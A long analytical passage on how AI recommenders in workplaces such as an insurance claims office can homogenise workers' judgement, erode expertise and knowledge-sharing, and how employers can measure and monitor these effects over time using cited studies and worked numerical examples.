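### Why some turnover helps

New recruits can bring back the disagreement that fast learning removes. In March's model, they know less on average than the people they replace, but what they know is less likely to be in the code already. Moderate turnover therefore improves the code when members learn quickly, but turnover makes it worse when they learn slowly, because people leave before they have learnt much. In both cases, turnover lowers members' average knowledge.

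Turnover matters more when the world changes. March ran a version in which each answer had a 2% chance of flipping each period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first and then fell to chance level, because once everyone agreed, nobody held the beliefs that had become correct. When 10% of members left each period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge.

This result exaggerates the danger for a real office. Nobody in the model observes reality directly, whereas an investigator who uncovers a new type of fraud can tell everyone. The model is too optimistic in another way, because it assumes the code can identify the members who know more than the code does. An office needs verified claims to identify them.

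March doesn't give employers a reason to drive out experienced people. When they hire someone from another insurer, they can get some of the benefit of turnover by recording the recruit's decisions for the first few weeks before showing any advice. March's recruits helped because they hadn't been chosen for agreeing with the code, so an office that hires people who already agree with its recommender's advice will gain much less.

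### Shared advice and shared mistakes

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) examines "unique human knowledge", its term for what people know that an AI does not. In the experiments, AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike, and their unique knowledge shrank. In simulations, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

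*Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, gives detailed figures from a 2021 experiment by Fügener and others. In the experiment, 458 people in the US each sorted 100 images into ten categories, such as breeds of dog. The AI classified 77 of the images correctly. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation, and some also saw how certain it was. The researchers fitted straight lines relating accuracy to the AI's certainty, for individuals and for simulated groups of up to ten. For an image on which the AI is 75% certain, those lines give the following accuracy.

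| | One person | Group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67% | 86% |
| AI's recommendation | 80% | 82% |
| Recommendation and AI's certainty | 79% | 86% |

Advice raises one person's accuracy by about 12 points but lowers the accuracy of a group's combined answer by four. Ten people working alone make different mistakes, which largely cancel out when their answers are combined. People who see the same recommendation tend to make the same mistakes, so combining ten of their answers is little more accurate than asking one person.

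The harm is limited to images for which the AI's certainty is fairly low. Above a certainty of about 81%, the group of ten does better with advice. At 30%, even a single person does worse with the advice, scoring 46% instead of 53%. Some people evidently gave up a right answer they would have reached on their own.

Group accuracy matters even though only one handler decides each claim, because when developers retrain the system on many handlers' decisions about similar claims, they are in effect combining those handlers' judgements. If the handlers make different mistakes, the new system can learn to avoid many of them, but it will learn any mistakes that all the handlers have copied from the old system.

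The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written medical cases in which combining several people with several AI models produced the most reliable diagnoses. The researchers attribute this to people and AI making systematically different errors. An employer that wants this benefit has to collect people's answers before they see the AI's.

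### Why the best workers may hold back

A recommender learns most from the best workers, who gain least from using it. The support agents' assistant, for example, learned from top performers' conversations but did not make the most skilled agents more productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether workers should be paid for the data they provide, because a later version trained on fewer original solutions may be worse at solving new problems. Their study did not test such payments.

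Experts may also withhold what they know. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) cites research in which workers did this when they expected an employer to reuse their knowledge against them, and more recent work that links it to fear of automation.

An expert may also lose money by sharing a method. Suppose the most accurate handler each month gets a £500 bonus, and the handler who checks weather records wins it half the time. Once all ten handlers use the method, the expert can expect to win only one month in ten, an average loss of £200 a month. If the method raises accuracy on 200 water-damage claims a week from 90% to 95%, the office avoids ten mistakes a week, saving £3,000 at £300 each. Both sides could gain if the office paid the expert to share the method, but under the existing bonus the expert earns more by keeping it private.

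### The knowledge-collapse model

Even workers with nothing to hide may stop producing new knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to show how this could happen to a whole community. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how burst pipes damage a house, from knowledge of a particular case, such as the state of one customer's kitchen.

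The result depends on several assumptions:

- A good decision needs both kinds of knowledge, and each makes the other more useful.
- The same effort produces both. A handler who investigates one kitchen also learns a little about burst pipes in general.
- The community pools what its members learn about general matters, but each person ignores this benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make.
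- The AI gives advice about the particular case, which replaces some of the person's own effort.

In the short run, each person gains from the advice and sensibly makes less effort. The community then adds less to its general knowledge, so the next generation gains less from effort and makes less of it too. If effort responds strongly enough to its rewards, the community can have two stable points, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate advice widens the range of starting knowledge levels that lead to collapse. Beyond some level of accuracy, the high-knowledge stable point disappears and every community ends up with no general knowledge.

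People can therefore be worse off in the long run with very accurate AI than with moderately accurate AI. In the model, better pooling of what people learn always makes them better off and collapse less likely. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that generates some general knowledge without human help. If this AI is not a perfect substitute for human effort, collapse can still occur, but some general knowledge survives.

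*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises five objections to the model. The most important for an employer is that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI advice, although the collapse depends on it. The extension only partly answers another objection, that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. This objection is strongest in fields where an AI can check its own ideas, and weaker in a claims office, where somebody has to inspect the property.

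Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model's cohorts are identical and never overlap. In most workplaces, people of different ages work together, and a senior handler can pass on knowledge that a recruit would not have picked up alone. Robbins argues that adding such people to the model would change the paper's core results about stability. That seems plausible for an office where senior staff still teach, but as junior programmers have found, people ask their senior colleagues fewer questions once they can ask an AI.

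### What has declined so far

The evidence that AI makes work more alike is stronger than the evidence that it makes work worse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which feedback from AI improved individual performance but led players to choose similar openings. In another experiment, people who used ChatGPT produced ideas that others rated as more creative. But among the ideas for a toy, only 6% of those produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of those that people produced alone.

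Science shows a similar pattern. According to the same review, scientists who adopted AI published 67% more papers and received about three times as many citations, but research that used AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. Papers that cited the same work were also 24% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that fewer new subfields were forming. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) notes that this evidence, from 41.3 million papers, is observational and covers several generations of AI. Scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive, or may have chosen topics with plenty of data for other reasons.

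*Doom Researching* (2026) describes an analysis of real GPT usage in which the diversity of ideas fell after the release of some new versions but rose in other periods. The analysts called this partial support for a feedback loop between people and AI.

Public sharing of programming knowledge has fallen. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the drop in activity there to people turning to AI. But a count of contributions does not measure their quality. If the missing questions had already been answered many times, the site has lost less knowledge than the drop in activity would imply.

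Similar decisions can also be a sign of progress. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices converge, and more so when the AI mentioned more objective facts. If a recommender leads every handler to ask for the policy number, the added uniformity does the office no harm.

At the support company, agents' messages became more alike with little change in overall quality. None of these studies shows an organisation's decisions getting worse because its workers had converged. Most did not test for this, and March's model suggests the loss would appear only when conditions changed and nobody still knew the alternative.

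### Paying for new methods

The office could start by dropping any bonus that makes handlers compete to be the most accurate, since experts then lose out by sharing what they know. It could then reward verified improvements. Even a £5,000 reward for the weather method would pay for itself in two weeks. Paying for every unusual solution would be a mistake, because handlers could then earn money for wrong ones.

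A single payment may not reassure an expert who fears the system will eventually replace them. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) cites a model in which collective ownership of workers' data encourages them to share knowledge. An employer could try a modest version by paying the whole team a share of the savings from each new release. If it can keep the promise, it should also promise not to use workers' contributions to cut their jobs or pay.

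### Leaving the hardest cases to several people

Working without advice preserves different ways of thinking as well as individual skill. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, used the image experiment to calculate the best way to divide tasks between people and AI. They concluded that the AI should handle easy images alone, and that people should use its advice on moderately difficult images and work without it on difficult ones.

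If there were enough people to judge each image once, the AI would decide 64 of the 100 images alone. One person with advice would decide each of the next 16, and groups working without advice would decide the 20 hardest. In the simulations, the researchers' method of dividing the work raised accuracy by 19.5 percentage points compared with having one unaided person judge each image. Giving everyone advice on every image raised it by 11.7 points, and leaving every image to the AI raised it by 8.9.

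In the claims office, four handlers would each judge the 100 low-confidence claims separately, without advice. At five minutes a claim, the three extra judgements would cost £500 a week, so the office would need about two more right decisions a week to recover that. Getting them depends on the handlers making different mistakes, which they may not do if they all learnt the job from the same recommender. The office should therefore test the method on settled claims first.

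### Varying the advice

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues recommend personalised advice, and report that it performed well for individuals and groups. Discovery at Carlson's *Smarts, Artificial and Human* describes a system that observes a person's decisions and adjusts the level of its advice to suit them. The claims recommender could withhold advice on water damage from the handler who is right 95% of the time, while still advising that handler on thefts. This would also keep worse advice from influencing the expert's examples.

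The image experiment suggests a cheaper option, which is to show people the AI's certainty. When people also saw it, the accuracy of a group of ten rose from 82% to about 86% at a certainty of 75%, although individuals did no better. Overall, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta found no meaningful improvement from showing certainty, but the group figure may matter more to an employer that combines many workers' decisions as training data.

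Another option is to show advice from more than one system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions about incomes, reoffending and dating. Seeing advice from three AIs usually made them more accurate, whether or not the AIs agreed. Advice from five AIs that were almost evenly split did not improve their accuracy. A handler may learn something from comparing two sound but different methods, but would still have to work out the case alone if shown five conflicting answers.

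A large insurer could also keep separate recommenders for different regions or types of claim. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves in a model that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. The paper also finds that a shared system that updates too quickly cannot reliably improve learning across a broad range of conditions.

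That need not contradict March, whose organisations did best when the organisational code learnt quickly from members who learnt slowly, because his code copied only members who knew more than it did. An office that has verified which handlers are right can retrain quickly on their decisions. If it retrains on everyone's decisions, it should leave enough time to find out which of their differing opinions are right.

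Some proposals would deliberately make the advice less accurate. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show that adding noise to case-specific advice can prevent collapse, and a summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. An employer should not copy this, because lowering accuracy from 90% to 85% in the claims office would produce 50 more wrong suggestions a week to protect against a collapse that nobody has observed. Better pooling of knowledge also helps in their model, without making any customer's decision worse.

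### Protecting minority methods in the training data

Ordinary retraining weights each method by how often people use it. If one handler in ten checks weather records, about 10% of the water-damage examples show that method, and an automatic filter may discard many of them because they differ from the rest. The developers should therefore record how handlers reached their decisions, including which records they opened and whom they called, and set aside a minimum number of examples of each method.

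They also need to find out whether an unusual method is good. The office would have to verify about 430 claims for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% accuracy. An expert who handles 20 water-damage claims a week would need five months to reach that number. If four colleagues also used the method, it would take about a month.

Until the test is finished, the developers should keep the examples but not recommend the method to everyone. If the method turns out to be worse, they can move its examples from the training data to an archive, since a method that fails this year may work when the weather, the repair firms or the fraudsters change. Old examples can be useful even without such a change, as Airbnb's developers found when they retrained their search model.

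## Tracking the effects over months and years

Claims handlers read a recommender's advice carefully on their first day with it because it is new. Using it has not yet changed their skills, and the developers have not yet retrained the system on their decisions. All of this may be different a year later. A one-day trial can show whether the advice helps new users, but not whether the feedback loop will improve their decisions or slowly make them worse.

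*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that most studies of AI advice last a single session, so they cannot show whether an effect persists. A prompt that makes people think at first may do nothing after a few months, once they have learnt to click through it. The few studies of repeated use mostly measure trust and reliance, which can seem appropriate even while independent judgement declines. In one, logistics experts came to trust a planning system although they knew it was imperfect, but nobody tested whether they could still plan as well without it.

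Extending a study by a few days reveals little about long-term effects. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), 28 physicians gave daily ratings of a clinical assistant over five days, and the ratings showed no significant trend. Only ten physicians completed all five days, and a sample that small could miss a substantial change.

### What to record from the first day

The claims office needs seven kinds of record.

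| Record | Where it comes from | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to right advice and to wrong advice | Investigators' checks on a random sample | The combined rate can rise for opposite reasons |
| Right and wrong overrides | The same checks | The share that is right can fall because the advice has improved |
| Time per claim and documents opened | Automatic log | Faster work may mean clearer advice or less reading |
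| Unaided performance | Claims without advice, and tests on settled claims | It needs a baseline from before launch |
| Variety of decisions | Several handlers judging the same settled claim | Agreement may mean a shared mistake |
| Outcomes | Later fraud findings, complaints and reopened claims | They arrive months late |
| System version | Automatic log | Updates often coincide with other changes |

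The office should record each outcome under the version of the recommender used on that claim, because a fraud discovered in September may involve a version that the developers replaced in April. It should also compare versions at the same age. If investigators eventually uncover 20 frauds in every 1,000 paid claims, half of them within six months, a version released six months ago will show no more than 10, while an older version of the same quality will show nearly 20.

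The office should also record what each mistake cost. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment at a US car parts chain, in which letting people adjust the inputs to an inventory system's forecasts raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gain varied by product, and forecast accuracy alone was not enough to gauge it.

### Two readings of rising adherence

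In the typical week, handlers follow 92% of suggestions. If they follow 95% six months later, retraining may have raised the share of right suggestions from 90% to 97.3%, with handlers exactly as careful as before. Or the suggestions may be no better and handlers may be checking them less, so that correct and mistaken overrides have both fallen by three eighths.

| Out of 1,000 claims | Typical week | Better advice | Less checking |
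|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Right advice followed | 865 of 900 (96%) | 935 of 973 (96%) | 878 of 900 (98%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 55 of 100 (55%) | 15 of 27 (56%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Right overrides | 45 | 12 | 28 |
| Wrong overrides | 35 | 38 | 22 |
| Right decisions | 910 | 947 | 906 |

The office gains 37 right decisions a week with better advice and loses four with less checking. Adherence is the same in both cases, but handlers follow 56% of wrong suggestions in the first and 72% in the second.

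The share of overrides that are right would mislead a manager. It drops from 56% to 24% when the advice improves, because fewer errors are left to correct, and stays at 56% when handlers check less.

Investigators can tell the two cases apart by reviewing a modest random sample of claims on which handlers followed the advice. In 300 such claims, they would expect to find about five mistakes if the advice had improved and about 23 if handlers were checking less.

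### Seven sales campaigns at Zara

Adherence can also rise because workers get better at recognising good advice. If the claims handlers made 5 wrong overrides instead of 35 and changed nothing else, adherence would again be 95%, and 940 decisions would be right.

Something like this may have happened at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer. In 2008 it piloted a recommender for clearance prices in two countries, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8%. Managers earned more when revenue was higher, so the company expected them to follow the suggestions once it introduced the system elsewhere. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed seven sales campaigns over the three and a half years from winter 2010. In the first campaign, managers followed 61.0% of suggestions in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries with franchises. They often cut prices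 that the system would have kept unchanged. Many still seemed to be using their old rule, which was to cut the price of anything unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale.

Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011, it began showing managers their revenue as a share of the full-price value of their stock, but this change had no clear effect on adherence. A year later, it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year, and adherence in the franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the other countries.

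The researchers attribute the rise to the clearer screen, not to any structural change in how the system chose prices. Better advice is therefore unlikely to explain it, but the study did not establish which individual overrides were right. Revenue improved over the same years, which is consistent with managers having learnt when to follow the system, though many other things could have raised it.

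The comparison between countries is also imperfect. Every country got the new screens at the same time, and managers in the own-store countries had helped to design them. Among franchise managers, adherence rose by 15.3 points in the quarter of managers with the lowest earlier adherence and fell by 4.7 points in the quarter with the highest. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that the change most affected those who had followed the system least. Some of this would have happened anyway, because unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average.

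### What each design can identify

An employer can follow workers over time in several ways, and each answers a different question.

| Design | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The total change since launch | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Staggered rollout | The effect of getting the system, compared with colleagues still waiting | The comparison ends once everyone has it |
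| Withdrawal | How well workers do now without advice | It doesn't show how they would have done without ever having had it |
| Outages | The same as withdrawal, without warning | They are short and may coincide with unusual work |
| Randomised access | The effect of the advice on otherwise similar workers or cases | Colleagues share habits, and some cases go without useful advice |
| Repeated surveys | Changes in opinions and reported habits | Different people may answer each time |

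The Polish colonoscopy study compared detection before and after clinics introduced AI, so a change in the patients could explain its result. Studying support agents during outages of their AI tool avoided that problem, but the outages may have coincided with easier chats.

Neither withdrawal nor random assignment of individual claims shows whether handlers have become less skilled since launch. Suppose handlers were right on 93% of claims before launch. After a year they are right on 91% with advice, and on 88% of randomly chosen claims without it. The advice appears to add three points, and switching it off now would indeed lower accuracy by three points. Only the measurement from before launch can reveal that the office is two points less accurate than before it bought the system, because handlers have lost some of their skill.

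Comparing people who chose to use a system with people who did not is the easiest design, but among the least reliable. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) followed 52,000 people on a chess website for more than five years. Anyone could ask an AI to review their finished games, and those who did appeared to improve. But these players were already keener and more skilled, and once the researchers accounted for this, the feedback had no average effect on learning. The researchers also used 42 updates to the website as natural experiments, since players did not choose when the updates happened, and found that AI feedback reduced the variety of play.

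### Five years with a robo-adviser

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) shows how much researchers can learn from a long record, even when people choose whether to use a system. The study examined a service for French employee savings plans that suggests how to divide money between funds. The service emails savers when their portfolios drift too far from their targets, and the savers decide what to do. The monthly data run from January 2016, 19 months before the service began, to June 2021. Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers mainly with people who had started to sign up and then declined.

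Subscribers stayed involved after joining the service. They logged in 0.28 more times a month, compared with an average of about one, and the increase lasted beyond the month they signed up. Their annual returns rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to those of people who had declined the service. About half of this gain came from how they adjusted their portfolios over time, and the rest from the change they made when they joined. Bianchi and Brière urge caution about these figures because five years is a short period for judging investments.

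The analysis of alerts is more convincing. The researchers knew the rule that triggered an alert, so they could work out when people who had declined the service would have received one. Subscribers were much more likely than these people to adjust their portfolios in the months when the rule triggered an alert. A general difference in motivation could not easily explain a change that appeared only when an alert arrived.

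The long record also covered two falls in the stock market, in late 2018 and early 2020. Subscribers adjusted their portfolios after only 22.5% of alerts in those periods, compared with 48% in ordinary months. A trial in one calm quarter would have missed this drop. When subscribers adjusted their portfolios, they followed the suggestion about 85% of the time, whether or not the market was falling. An employer that logged only accepted and rejected suggestions would therefore have seen steady adherence and missed the alerts that people ignored.

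Leaving savers in control lowered returns only slightly on average, by 0.025 or 0.054 percentage points a year (the paper gives both figures), compared with having the service make every adjustment automatically. But about one saver in 20 did at least 2.9 points worse than they would have with automatic adjustment, and a similar share did at least 1.3 points better.

The study measured savers' attention, trades and returns, but not how well they could invest without the algorithm. TSE Reflect's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025) describes a combination of algorithm and human oversight as enhancing financial skills as well as returns. The combination may improve skills, but these data can't show whether it does.

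### What people do and what they report

Logs of programmers' activity can reveal changes that surveys miss. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 400 programmers who had used the JetBrains AI assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 who had never used it. JetBrains, which makes both the assistant and the code editors, supplied two years of logs containing 152 million actions.

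| Average change per month | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Text pasted from elsewhere | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |
| Debugging sessions | No clear trend | −0.46 |

AI users made about 17 extra deletions for every 100 extra characters they typed, compared with about 10 for non-users. This fits the idea that AI users write more and then discard more, though the logs do not record why anyone deleted anything.

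The researchers also surveyed 62 programmers who used AI. Most (82%) thought they had become more productive, but half had noticed no change in how often they edited their code, and 53% had noticed no change in how often they switched between tasks. The gap between the survey and the logs is a good reason for an employer to keep logs instead of relying on what workers remember, although it does not prove that anyone misjudged their own habits, because the two covered different samples.

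Sergeyuk and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused the changes. AI users were more active from the start, and some "non-users" may have used other AI tools. People who tried the assistant and then stopped are in neither group, so the results for AI users describe only those who kept using it. The researchers also fitted a single trend to a period that began before ChatGPT's release, so it does not show whether habits changed when people adopted the assistant.

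Surveys can record things that logs can't, such as confidence. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23. On an eight-point scale, average trust in AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9, while average trust in its data safety fell from 5.9 to 4.9. A single general question about trust could have missed both changes.

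These figures are weak evidence about how any individual changed. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people left or joined between them, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. One headline finding is that a particular way of combining thinking, web searches and ChatGPT became much more common, but the increase was from three people to nine and could be due to chance. The study had no comparison group, and participants rated their own ability to verify answers. Their accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest, but this does not show that anyone's skill declined over six months.

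An employer that surveys its workers should question the same people each time and use codes instead of names to match their answers. It should also ask for a judgement it can check. For example, handlers could estimate how many of the last 100 suggestions were wrong, and the office could compare their estimates with the investigators' results.

### Keeping one version fixed

When workers and the system change together, average performance can't show which of them is responsible. The special issue's introduction describes a system built by Te'eni and colleagues in which people and a model classified messages from cybersecurity forums and gave each other feedback. Both improved over eight rounds, but the people may have learnt from the model or just improved with practice.

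A large insurer could separate these effects by keeping the launch version for a random half of its handlers while the others receive updates. Suppose accuracy with advice starts at 91% in both groups. Six months later, it is 90% with the launch version and 92.5% with the updates. A manager who saw only the updated group would report a gain of 1.5 points. Comparing the groups suggests that the updates raised accuracy by 2.5 points and that something else lowered it by 1 point.

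That loss could mean handlers have become less careful or claims have become harder. To find out which, the insurer can run the launch version on recent claims with verified answers. If it is still right on 90% of them, harder claims are a less likely explanation. The developers should still repair any serious fault in the launch version and record the date of the repair.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 92.5%, investigators would need to verify about 2,000 claims in each group, and more if handlers differ greatly. An office with ten handlers can't verify that many in six months, but it can still compare adherence, time per claim and documents opened, because it logs those for every claim.

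A small office can also keep the test fixed by always using the launch version's mistakes as the planted errors in its 40 settled claims a week. If each of the ten handlers judges four a week, 208 such claims last a year. After each quarter, the office would know the catch rate to within about four points. A falling catch rate in live work is hard to interpret, because a later version may have removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. A fall on the fixed claims would suggest that the handlers have become worse at catching mistakes.

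### A one-year plan for the claims office

Each week, investigators would check 75 randomly chosen claims. Handlers already decide 50 of these before seeing any advice, and they get no advice afterward on half of those 50. The remaining 25 of the 75 would be ordinary claims, which handlers decide with the advice on screen.

| When | What the office does |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Tests unaided accuracy twice, saves a copy of the launch version and writes down its thresholds |
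| Months 1 to 3 | Does not retrain, and analyses the first month separately because habits are still forming |
| Month 4 | Releases a retrained version to five handlers if it passes the fixed tests, and leaves the other five on the launch version |
| Month 6 | Repeats the unaided test and compares the two groups' logs |
| Month 7 | Gives everyone the version that did better on verified claims |
| Month 9 | Reviews the quarter's results and surveys the same handlers again |
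| Month 12 | Repeats the unaided test and decides whether to keep, limit or withdraw the advice |

Some results should lead to action before the year is over.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Adherence has risen by three points or more, and investigators find over 12 mistakes in 300 claims on which handlers followed the advice | Pause retraining |
| The catch rate on the fixed claims is ten points lower than in the first quarter | Pause retraining and give handlers more time to check |
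| The system's live inputs do not match the underlying records | Withdraw advice on the affected claims that day |
| Advice is right on fewer than 85% of 300 checked claims over four weeks | Withdraw advice until the developers find the cause |
| After six months, accuracy is at least two points lower with advice than without it | Keep advice only on types of claim where it seems to help |

Pausing retraining leaves the current advice in place and keeps the developers from training on decisions from a quarter when handlers let more of the system's errors through. They can resume retraining once the catch rate recovers, or train only on verified claims in the meantime.

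Under the six-month rule, the office acts before the difference in accuracy is statistically certain. If it checks 25 claims a week decided with advice and 25 decided without, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.2 percentage points after three months, 3.0 after six and 2.1 after a year. If handlers are right on 93% of claims alone and 91% with advice, the office makes 20 fewer right decisions a week with the advice. At £300 each, that costs £156,000 over six months. If the advice in fact made no difference to accuracy, the office would limit it by mistake about one time in 11, and would lose only the time the advice saves.

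If unaided accuracy has fallen since launch, the office should not withdraw all the advice at once. In the example where handlers' accuracy had dropped from 93% to 88% without advice but was 91% with it, doing so would cause 30 extra mistakes a week. The office could start with the types of claim on which handlers still do best alone, schedule practice on the others, and withdraw advice from each type once handlers do at least as well without it. A fault in the system would justify moving faster, since bad advice may cause more mistakes than lack of practice does.
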